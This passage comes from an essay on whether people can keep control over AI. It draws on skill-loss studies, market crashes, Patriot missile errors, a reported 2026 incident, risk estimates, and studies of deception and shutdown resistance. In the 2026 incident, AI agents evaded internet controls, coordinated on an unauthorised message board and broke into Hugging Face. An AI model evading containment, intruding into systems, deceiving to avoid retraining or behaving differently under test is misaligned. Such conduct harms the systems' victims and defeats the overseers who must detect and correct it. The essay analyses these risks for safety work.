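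In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming tool with or without AI assistance. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to supervise an AI programmer. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who mostly let it write the code. The trial was small, covered a single short task, and measured how much people learned, not whether they lost skills they already had.

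Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger randomised trial of nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one did 48% better on maths practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the drop in exam scores.

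Experienced professionals may also lose skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the figure was 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the difference.

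These studies show that delegation can make it harder to take a decision back, but not that it makes it impossible. A student who does badly on an exam may still be able to learn the material, and the doctors might recover their old skill after a few weeks of practice. The studies also give some support to the defenders of human control, because the hints in the Turkish trial show that designers can make AI that helps people without weakening their skills. It is less certain that companies will sell such tools, since people may prefer ones that just give them the answer.

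### What would decide between the two readings

This evidence could mean that people are delegating sensibly and keeping their authority. They leave AI the routine actions, most of which they could undo, and spend their limited attention on plans and on the changes that need it most. The evidence could also mean that people have authority in name only. They approve dangerous commands without reading them, accept code nobody has looked at, and supervise research through filters that other AI systems operate.

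The second reading fits individual actions better. The testers who approved dangerous commands had almost no real authority over what the agent did next. The first reading is more plausible for plans and goals, because users often reject plans and companies still decide what to build. But none of these studies tested whether people can tell when a plan is bad, and the argument from inferiority depends mostly on decisions about plans and goals.

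A company could also test this by occasionally planting a serious but harmless flaw in a plan or research conclusion, without telling the reviewers which one has it, and recording whether they catch it. It would have to count false alarms as well, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every flaw. It could then repeat the test as the reviewers became more used to the AI. If the share they caught fell from 60% to 40%, about 100 planted flaws in each period would usually be enough to detect the change. That is a small number for a company that handles thousands of changes a month.

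Reviewers also need to be able to get a different answer when they want one. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid in their recommendations as Llama across the 20 business decisions that Park used to test it. A manager who caught a flaw might have to do the work herself or find another system.

A company could test whether its people can do the work without AI by taking it away from a few randomly chosen teams for a week or two. It would check whether those teams could keep essential work going and understood what the AI had built well enough to change it. The teams would certainly be slower, but that alone wouldn't mean they had lost their authority.

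A team can have one of these two abilities without the other. If it could do the work itself but missed the planted flaws, it could take its decisions back but wouldn't know when to. A team that caught every flaw but couldn't manage without the AI would have the same problem as Kaczynski's society, which depends on its machines too much to turn them off.

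## Can people still intervene when events run at machine speed?

Even a reviewer who catches every flaw can't prevent damage that happens before she looks. Stock markets are a good place to study this problem because machines there have for years traded faster than people can follow, and regulators have timed the failures to the second.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a large investor's computer program began selling 75,000 "E-Mini" contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 index of American shares. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staff of the CFTC and the SEC, the American regulators for derivatives and securities.

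The program was set to sell 9% as many contracts as had been traded in the previous minute, so if traders had exchanged 10,000, it would try to sell 900. This makes sense when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but high-speed trading firms were soon passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep them. The program reacted to the rising volume by selling even more, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

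The E-Mini fell 5% in about four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in it for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and a few sold for a cent. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points and about $1 trillion was briefly wiped out, but most prices had roughly returned to normal by three o'clock.

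A trader who looked at her screen at 2:45 and took a minute to work out what was happening would have missed the turning point. Trading paused automatically at 2:45:28, under conditions that people at the exchange had chosen beforehand. The pause lasted five seconds, which is too short for anyone to think much but long enough for programs to reset and new orders to arrive.

Some of the human precautions made the crash worse. Many trading firms had sensibly protected themselves with rules for pausing in a wild market, and a lot of them pulled out at about the same time. One firm's withdrawal may make little difference, but a market can run out of buyers if many firms withdraw at once, according to the regulators' list of lessons reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010).

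People did more good after the market closed. The exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from a reference price and let the others stand. So a person who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who had sold it for $17 didn't. The cutoff was only roughly fair, and many traders complained, but it removed the most absurd results of the crash.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

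Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, had much more warning on 1 August 2012 and still lost over $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out how it happened:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a piece of trading software but leaves it on its servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the function that tells this software when an order is complete, and doesn't retest it |
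| Late July 2012 | A technician installs new software on seven servers and misses the eighth |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | Automatic e-mails about the fault start to arrive. Staff get 97 of them before the market opens and act on none |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping. Senior staff see large holdings building up |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders |

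The system was supposed to fill 212 small customer orders. Instead, it made about four million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight's staff noticed almost at once that something was wrong, but their monitoring tool lagged, and they couldn't tell where the shares were coming from. They looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old software on those servers too.

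Knight could have disconnected the system from the market at any time, but its staff had no guidance on when to do so, so they faced Wiener's problem of not knowing when to use the off switch. The firm lost about $10 million a minute on average, so they should have disconnected first and looked for the cause afterwards. But they didn't know how much waiting was costing, and they would have had to work it out during the same 45 minutes.

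An automatic limit would have stopped the system much faster. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but nothing happened when the total passed it. Knight ended with positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within a second. At that rate, even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the system in about 41 seconds.

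Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but nobody had connected such limits to the system that failed. An SEC rule had required brokers to set limits for the whole firm since July 2011, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under it, according to an SEC announcement (2013).

Knight had also learned little from a smaller accident ten months earlier, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used test data in a live market. It fixed that system but didn't check whether others could fail in a similar way. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the July installation could have prevented the disaster. The speed of the machines made Knight's mistake enormously expensive, but most of the chances to prevent it came when people had time to act.

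### Automatic halts since 2010

In 1988, the year after a severe crash, American exchanges adopted rules for halting the whole stock market. These halts, known as circuit breakers, don't depend on anyone's judgment on the day. Before 2020 they had stopped trading on only one day, in October 1997, according to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020). They did not stop trading during the 2010 crash.

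Within five weeks of that crash, regulators had approved a new circuit breaker for large companies' shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. A later system, described in NYSE's *LULD Plan*, also blocks trades outside a band of permitted prices, so nobody can sell a $40 share for a cent. In 2012 the exchanges also changed the market-wide rules. Trading now halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day.

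These rules had their first real test in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator reviewed the four halts in the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report* (2021), which gives these times:

| Date | Time between opening and halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 4 minutes 13 seconds | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 5 minutes 44 seconds | Down 9.5% |
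| 16 March | 1 second | Down 12% |
| 18 March | 3 hours 26 minutes | Down 5.2% |

No official could have called the third halt in time, since prices reached the limit one second after the market opened. But the halt lasted 15 minutes, and a halt that long lets people intervene because they have time to read the news, telephone a client and change an order.

The working group concluded that the halts worked as intended and seemed to calm the market without doing harm, but the exchanges were judging their own rules, with advice from large trading firms. An academic paper, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, also concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. It finds that trading picked up, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most, although prices jumped around more just after trading resumed, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices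 widened.

There were only four halts, and nobody can know what would have happened without them. On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which it had halted. The halts may still have worked, because circuit breakers are meant to keep trading orderly, and the pandemic really had made many companies less valuable.

Trading halts can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, during a scare about the Chinese economy, the newer rules stopped trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports that the exchanges made things worse by responding at different times and in different ways. The exchanges then had to agree on common procedures.

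People have therefore kept some control over very fast markets, mainly by deciding beforehand when the machines must stop. In the first half of 2020, a task force of about 45 people met ten times to consider whether to change the market-wide rules, drawing on earlier experience with limits that had been too low. The exchanges also test the halts four times a year. This is good evidence that rules made at a human pace can govern machines that act in milliseconds, at least when the same kind of danger recurs and people survive it each time.

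### One minute to decide

Missile defence crews cannot pause an incoming missile the way an exchange can halt trading. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the soldiers operating the battery had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did little to prepare them for false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

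Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the event in his book *Army of None* (2018). The crew saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers. She did not intend to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

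In the first case people approved the computer's mistake, and in the second they seem not to have realised that they were approving anything. Both crews had formal authority over the weapon but very little in practice. The harm also differed in kind from the stock market losses, because nobody could undo it when the day ended.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. It noted that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. The two losses amount to one in about 20,000 flights. The board recommended giving the operators more involvement and control. That would have made pilots safer, but the Patriots also shot down Iraqi missiles, and operators who took longer to check every target might have let some of those through to the troops on the ground.

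American policy still allows automatic firing when there is very little time to respond. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, as revised in 2023, requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It also exempts some defensive systems from the extra review by senior officials that it requires for other autonomous weapons. The exempt systems protect bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers, while an operator watches and can step in.

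Governments have drawn a stricter line for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Leaders might have only minutes to respond to a report of incoming missiles, but the two governments have apparently judged that an automatic mistake would be so terrible that they would rather risk responding too late.

### The attack on Hugging Face

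The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, lasted days in July 2026, but the people responsible for the attacking systems still found out too late to stop it. OpenAI was testing how good several of its models were at hacking, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models, mainly an unreleased one, got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

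OpenAI asked three outside researchers to investigate what the agents had done. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

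A person spending ten seconds on each message or file would need more than 190 hours to get through them all. The agents had produced more than people could check, as at the software company whose reviewers couldn't keep up with its code. But a single glance at an unauthorised message board might have been enough for someone to realise that something was wrong.

OpenAI traced the behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face back to May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others.

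The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems for about four and a half days, and the attack was over by 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, at least a week after the attack ended. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI found this out when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

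The victim's defenders therefore acted before the agents' owner did. This is partly encouraging, because a society with many alert defenders doesn't have to rely on each AI company to watch its own systems. But the people who could most easily have turned the agents off didn't know they had a reason to.

In a technical report, OpenAI (2026) finds that the automatic safeguards on its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but the company hadn't applied them to this research. Knight had made much the same mistake when it used automatic shutdowns in one part of the firm but not in the part that failed. However, showing that a safeguard would have caught a known attack is easier than showing that it would catch the next one, and more capable agents might learn to evade it.

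The outside investigation is less informative about why people were slow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Information about the warnings missed in May and June therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself.

This loss of control was active, because the agents evaded the limits on them, and partly passive, because people had stopped watching closely enough to notice. It was temporary, and OpenAI has since promised more monitoring and a stronger process for responding to incidents. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on her blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", though whether she is right depends partly on how people respond to it.

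### Choosing to slow down

The companies did slow down for a while. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards, and OpenAI was using it to prepare the models for release. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Six days after restarting that run, OpenAI began to release a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

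On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted hacking tests by outside evaluators and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent had got round restrictions on its internet access during training on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the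 planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses show that people can still stop some of the most powerful AI systems when they decide to. The companies own the computers, so they didn't need anyone else's permission. They paused even though a delayed model earns nothing, which is a counterexample to the idea that competition makes restraint impossible.

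But the pauses were short and partial, and each company decided for itself when to end them. Their rivals also carried on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, and Google announced a new frontier model eight days after that. If one company stopped for a year while its rivals continued, AI in general would keep improving almost as fast.

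In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed dealing with this problem by having AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, having the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and having countries cooperate on it. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right".

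The first of these steps is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others, and Altman promised to match it. Inside evaluators could notice a problem sooner, which would have helped in July, but they wouldn't slow anything down. The two proposals that would affect the pace depend on rivals agreeing to them. In February, Anthropic had also weakened its earlier promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, saying it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

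Other powerful people opposed a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need one, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. He thinks companies can handle such problems individually, and the delay is some evidence for that. Donald Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and promised never to stifle AI.

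On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. That could help them avoid misunderstandings in an emergency, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

### What a wider case would lack

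Stock exchanges can halt trading because stopping does little harm. Investors still own their shares 15 minutes later, and shops and hospitals stay open in the meantime. If AI systems also ran the shops and hospitals, halting them might be as dangerous as the problem that prompted the halt. People could prepare by keeping manual systems ready, but they would have to pay for these and practise using them through years when nothing went wrong.

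Trading halts also depend on a number that everyone can see, such as a 7% fall in the S&P 500. We have no such number for how much real authority people have, so a society might become dangerously dependent on AI without anybody noticing. People could get a rough measure by planting flaws in the AI's work to see whether reviewers find them, or by taking the AI away for a week to see how well they manage without it. But the results would be harder to agree on than a share price, and companies would have reasons to dispute them just when a halt seemed necessary.

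The American exchanges responded inconsistently in 2015 even though they follow common rules under one regulator. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI today, which makes coordination between them possible, but they are in more than one country and no regulator oversees them all. Systems that had spread would be harder still to stop. OpenAI could stop its own training run, but a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download can't switch off the copies on other people's computers.

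People could also undo or survive most mistakes in the market. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and even Knight lost only money. This gave people time to learn. The exchanges revised their market-wide halts two years after the 2010 crash and didn't need them for another eight years. The Patriot shootdowns killed people, but the army could still improve its training and procedures. People couldn't learn this way from a mistake that left nobody able to change the rules.

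People also have to understand the machines well enough to choose the limits. The people who met to review the trading halts understood shares and knew what a bad day in the market looked like. People setting limits for an AI system that designs drugs or writes other AI systems might need AI to tell them where the limits should be, and to revise those limits as the systems changed. The halts would still work automatically, but whether they kept people in control would depend on how well anyone could check the AI's advice.

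## How likely is a catastrophe once control is lost?

People could lose control and later regain it, or never regain it and live well anyway. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is therefore

chance of catastrophe = (chance that people lose control) × (chance of catastrophe if they do).

Suppose two people have studied the evidence on code reviewers and stock markets, and agree that the chance of losing control is 50%. One thinks losing control would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so she should put the overall chance of such a catastrophe at 5%. The other thinks it would have a 95% chance, so he should put the overall chance at 47.5%.

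People can also agree about the overall risk for very different reasons. Someone who is 90% sure that people will lose control, but sees only a 10% chance that this would be catastrophic, puts the overall risk at 9%. Someone who sees only a 10% chance of losing control, but thinks this would almost certainly be catastrophic, arrives at about the same figure. The first person might do more good by trying to make life go well after control is lost, while the second should work mainly on keeping control.

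The chance of catastrophe also depends on whether AI systems take control (active loss) or people let it go (passive loss), so an estimate for one could be badly wrong for the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that active loss has a 10% chance of happening and would be catastrophic 90% of the time, while passive loss has a 40% chance and would be catastrophic 15% of the time. Active loss then adds 9 percentage points to the overall risk and passive loss adds 6, even though passive loss is four times as likely.

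### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith uses a chain of six steps to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the last column shows the probabilities multiplied together.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
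| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

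Carlsmith's estimate for the last step hardly changes the total, but a lower one would have. At 50%, the total would have been 2.7%, and at 10%, about 0.5%. He says he hadn't thought about this step very much and that the numbers in general are unstable. When he tried low and high values for all the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Carlsmith's 95% is easier to understand given that the earlier steps already assume AI systems with faulty objectives have permanently disempowered nearly everyone, without anyone intending it. He thinks that sharing power with AI might eventually be right, especially if the AI systems were conscious and cooperative, but he wants people to choose this deliberately and with full knowledge of what they are doing.

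Carlsmith's 95% covers only scenarios that are mainly about misaligned AI seeking power, so it doesn't apply to a world in which people gradually hand their decisions to well-behaved AI. Someone could accept his figure and still think that the losses of control predicted by the arguments from inferiority and speed would usually turn out well.

The figure also depends on which stage counts as losing control. Carlsmith thinks people might contain even very harmful AI systems, for instance by recalling products, passing laws or agreeing on worldwide bans. He therefore gives only a 40% chance that trillion-dollar damage would lead to permanent disempowerment. If "losing control" means reaching trillion-dollar damage, its probability is 13.5%, and the chance of catastrophe afterwards is 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%. If it means permanent disempowerment, its probability is 5.4%, and the chance of catastrophe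 afterwards is 95%. The overall risk is 5.1% either way, so two people who agree on all these estimates could still quote very different chances of catastrophe after a loss of control.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He didn't publish new figures for each step, but most of the increase must have come from the first five, which together give the probability that misaligned AI permanently disempowers people. He was already nearly certain of the last step, that this would be a catastrophe, and raising it to 100% would only have brought the total to 5.4%.

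*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) follows Carlsmith in treating permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims. But Carlsmith's appendix also gives a three-step version of his argument that combines them. Its last step, which he puts at 20%, is that misaligned systems disempower people "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe". His overall risk estimate is still about 5%, but the shorter version doesn't show how likely he thought disempowerment was, or how bad he thought it would be.

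### What experts say

Surveys of experts often combine the two claims in the same way. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It asked some of them how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%.

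A researcher who thought people had an 80% chance of losing control, and that one loss in eight would lead to extinction or disempowerment, would have answered 10%. So would one who put the chance of losing control at 11% but thought it would nearly always lead to one of those outcomes. The question also combines the two outcomes. Someone who expects humanity to die out and someone who expects it to live comfortably with no say in anything could both give a high answer, though the second might not consider that future a catastrophe.

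The wording also seems to have affected the answers. Other researchers in the same survey estimated the chance that future AI advances of any kind would have this result, and their median was 5%. But a result can't be more likely to happen through one particular cause than through all causes together. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but mentioning a loss of control may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

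A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), gives separate figures for different risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts each rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

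Two of the 24 risks are especially relevant. The first, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, resembles active loss of control. On average, experts gave it a 9% chance of causing catastrophic harm with mitigation and about 17% without. The second, loss of human agency, is closer to passive loss of control because it includes people delegating key decisions to AI. Its average estimate with mitigation was between 5% and 10%, since all 24 risks exceeded 5% and only five others exceeded 10%.

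These figures are high for a five-year period, but "catastrophic" here means much less than an existential catastrophe. A million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion would count. According to Carlsmith, Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, and it did not destroy humanity's potential. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

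The experts' comments suggest that they also had very different harms in mind. One expert gave loss of human agency a 10% chance of being catastrophic, or 5% with mitigation, because cheap safeguards rarely address gradual disempowerment. Another gave it a 10% chance of causing severe harm, one level below catastrophic, partly because people who relied on chatbots for emotional support might kill themselves. Both concerns are serious, but only the first has much to do with who controls the future.

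The participants were specialists in AI risk, many of them probably more worried than other experts, and they didn't need a record of accurate forecasting. A five-year period also tells us little about a process that might take decades. Each expert gave one set of figures for each risk, covering both whether it would happen and how bad it would be if it did. Some commented that AI pursuing its own goals was unlikely but could be "rapidly catastrophic" if it happened. Their figures might match those of someone who thought it was likely but usually harmless.

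The *International AI Safety Report* also records wide disagreement about whether people will lose control at all. Some experts find active loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others think it only modestly likely but worth attention because it could be so severe.

A survey could fairly easily separate the chance of losing control from the chance that losing it would be a catastrophe. It could first ask how likely people are, by 2100, to lose the ability to steer what happens. It could then ask respondents to suppose that this had happened, and to estimate how likely people would be to regain that ability within 50 years. If people didn't regain it, how likely would most of them be to live worse than people do today, and how likely would humanity be to lose most of its potential? The answers would still be guesses, but they would show whether experts disagreed about the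 machines, the politics or the value of being in charge. Duvenaud's estimate of doom depends heavily on what he values, which suggests that the last of these could matter a great deal.

### Whether people can take control back

A city that lets AI run its water supply can take back control if it still employs engineers who can work the valves and its council can cancel the contract. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that delegation alone doesn't permanently disempower humanity, because people may keep the right to decide, other options to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss is existential only if it is permanent and people have no realistic way to undo it.

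This requirement excludes many scenarios that people would call a loss of control. OpenAI lost control of its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, but regained it. Recovery also doesn't have to restore the world as it was. If people overthrew a government run by AI and set up a new kind of parliament, humanity would have regained its influence even if every old institution were gone.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three existential outcomes, which can overlap: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Extinction needs a separate argument because people are spread across the planet and live in very different circumstances. If an AI-caused famine killed most people in large cities, fishing villages and mountain farms could survive if they managed to adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why these communities would die out too.

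Permanent disempowerment needs much less explanation, because by their definition it can be an existential outcome even if people survive and prosper. But someone who believes that people could lose control and things could still go well would say that this definition assumes what she disputes, that a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe. The requirement that people can't undo the loss is more useful to both sides, because whether they can undo it is a question of fact.

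It is hard to tell in advance whether a loss of control will be permanent, since one that has lasted a century might end the following year. But people can look at whether recovery is getting harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who have lost control have a 20% chance of regaining it in each decade. The chance that they still lack it after a century is only 11%. If the chance instead starts at 20% but halves every decade, as experienced people retire and machines take over more of the work, there is about a 65% chance that they never regain control. A loss is therefore likely to be permanent if the means of recovery disappear faster than people use them.

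In passive loss, these means can wear away without anyone attacking them. In active loss, AI systems may also work against recovery. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He also considers a compromise in which people can't defeat misaligned AI systems and agree to share power with them. He doubts it would last, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power and plenty of opportunities to get it.

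### What the AI systems would do with control

If people can't take control back, the outcome depends heavily on how well aligned the AI systems are when they gain control. While people are still in charge, they can retrain a system if they find a fault in its aims, but once they lose control they may have to live with whatever faults remain.

An AI system that gains power won't necessarily misuse it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that a leading mathematical result about power-seeking treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent could want this kind of power to help humanity, as a doctor might want to run a hospital to treat more patients. So even if we proved that AI would seek power, we wouldn't know how well people would live afterwards.

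Carlsmith isn't persuaded by the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is right and do it. One example he gives is an AI system trained to play a version of chess in which players try to lose. Becoming more intelligent wouldn't make it start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even if it fully understood what people meant by "good". He takes more seriously the possibility that intelligent systems would learn to cooperate because it benefits them, but he thinks it unwise to rely on this when people would have so little to offer in return.

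The best evidence about how future AI systems would behave comes from studies of present ones, and it is limited. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues examine 19 recent studies of eight properties that could contribute to active loss of control, such as deceiving people strategically and resisting shutdown. Three members of the team independently judged whether each study really measured the property, whether it covered enough of it, and whether its findings were likely to apply outside the laboratory.

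They conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability. Deception had the most support, from several separate demonstrations, but it was unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or just repeating patterns in response to artificial prompts. The two studies of whether AI could copy itself and spread without help had conflicting results. The evidence was slightly against models understanding their own situation, though other ways of scoring the studies could have reversed this.

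The studies cover systems released up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the most advanced ones. None of the studies was very likely to apply to the real world. For the most dangerous behaviour, that may be unavoidable, since no responsible researcher would let an AI system escape to find out what it would do. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face partly fills this gap, because it happened by accident on real computers and showed that AI agents can evade the limits placed on them outside artificial settings.

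These findings are mainly evidence about whether AI systems would take control, and much weaker evidence about how they would use it. A system that lies to avoid retraining might be protecting a harmful goal or a harmless one, and the difference would matter a lot to people who lost control to it. Uuk and colleagues also leave out passive loss of control, in which people willingly hand their decisions to AI, so their results don't show how well people would fare in that case.

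Good behaviour in tests isn't strong evidence of good behaviour later. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that AI models now more often tell tests apart from real use, which makes it harder to detect dangerous abilities before release. A model that behaves well in a test may be well aligned, or it may have recognised the test. The child in Cotra's story, who has to choose someone to run his company, faces the same problem, because an applicant may do well in a work trial because he knows it is a trial.

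Alignment affects both the chance of losing control and what happens afterwards. People are more likely to hand over decisions to AI systems they trust. If that trust is justified, better alignment could make losing control more likely but a catastrophe afterwards less likely. If developers only learned to make AI *look* aligned, people would be more likely to lose control and no safer afterwards. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the chance of losing control by the chance of a catastrophe afterwards if the two estimates rested on different assumptions about alignment.

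### Whether AI still needs people

Even a badly aligned AI system would have a reason to keep people alive if it depended on them. Someone has to repair power stations, replace broken computers and build the factories that make new chips. If robots couldn't yet do this work, an AI system that killed everyone would soon stop running.

An AI system's need for human workers would protect people's survival better than their welfare. Slave owners needed their slaves and still treated them terribly. Carlsmith lists several ways an AI system could get people to work for it, including pay, promises, persuasion and threats. The system might pay them well, or it might frighten them instead if that were cheaper.

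People whom an AI system still needs could also recover control by refusing to work. Technicians who maintained its data centres, for example, could threaten to leave them without power or cooling. But they would have to act together, and the system could offer more money to those who stayed. It would also have a strong reason to automate their jobs.

If people lose control while machines still depend on human workers, they may have years to notice and respond, but they may have no such period if robots already run the mines, factories and power stations. Researchers could measure this dependence by estimating how long an economy's essential machines would keep running if all their human workers stayed at home. Most would probably run for only days or weeks at present. If that rose to several years, people would have lost one of their main protections, even if nothing else about their lives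 had changed.

### One system or many

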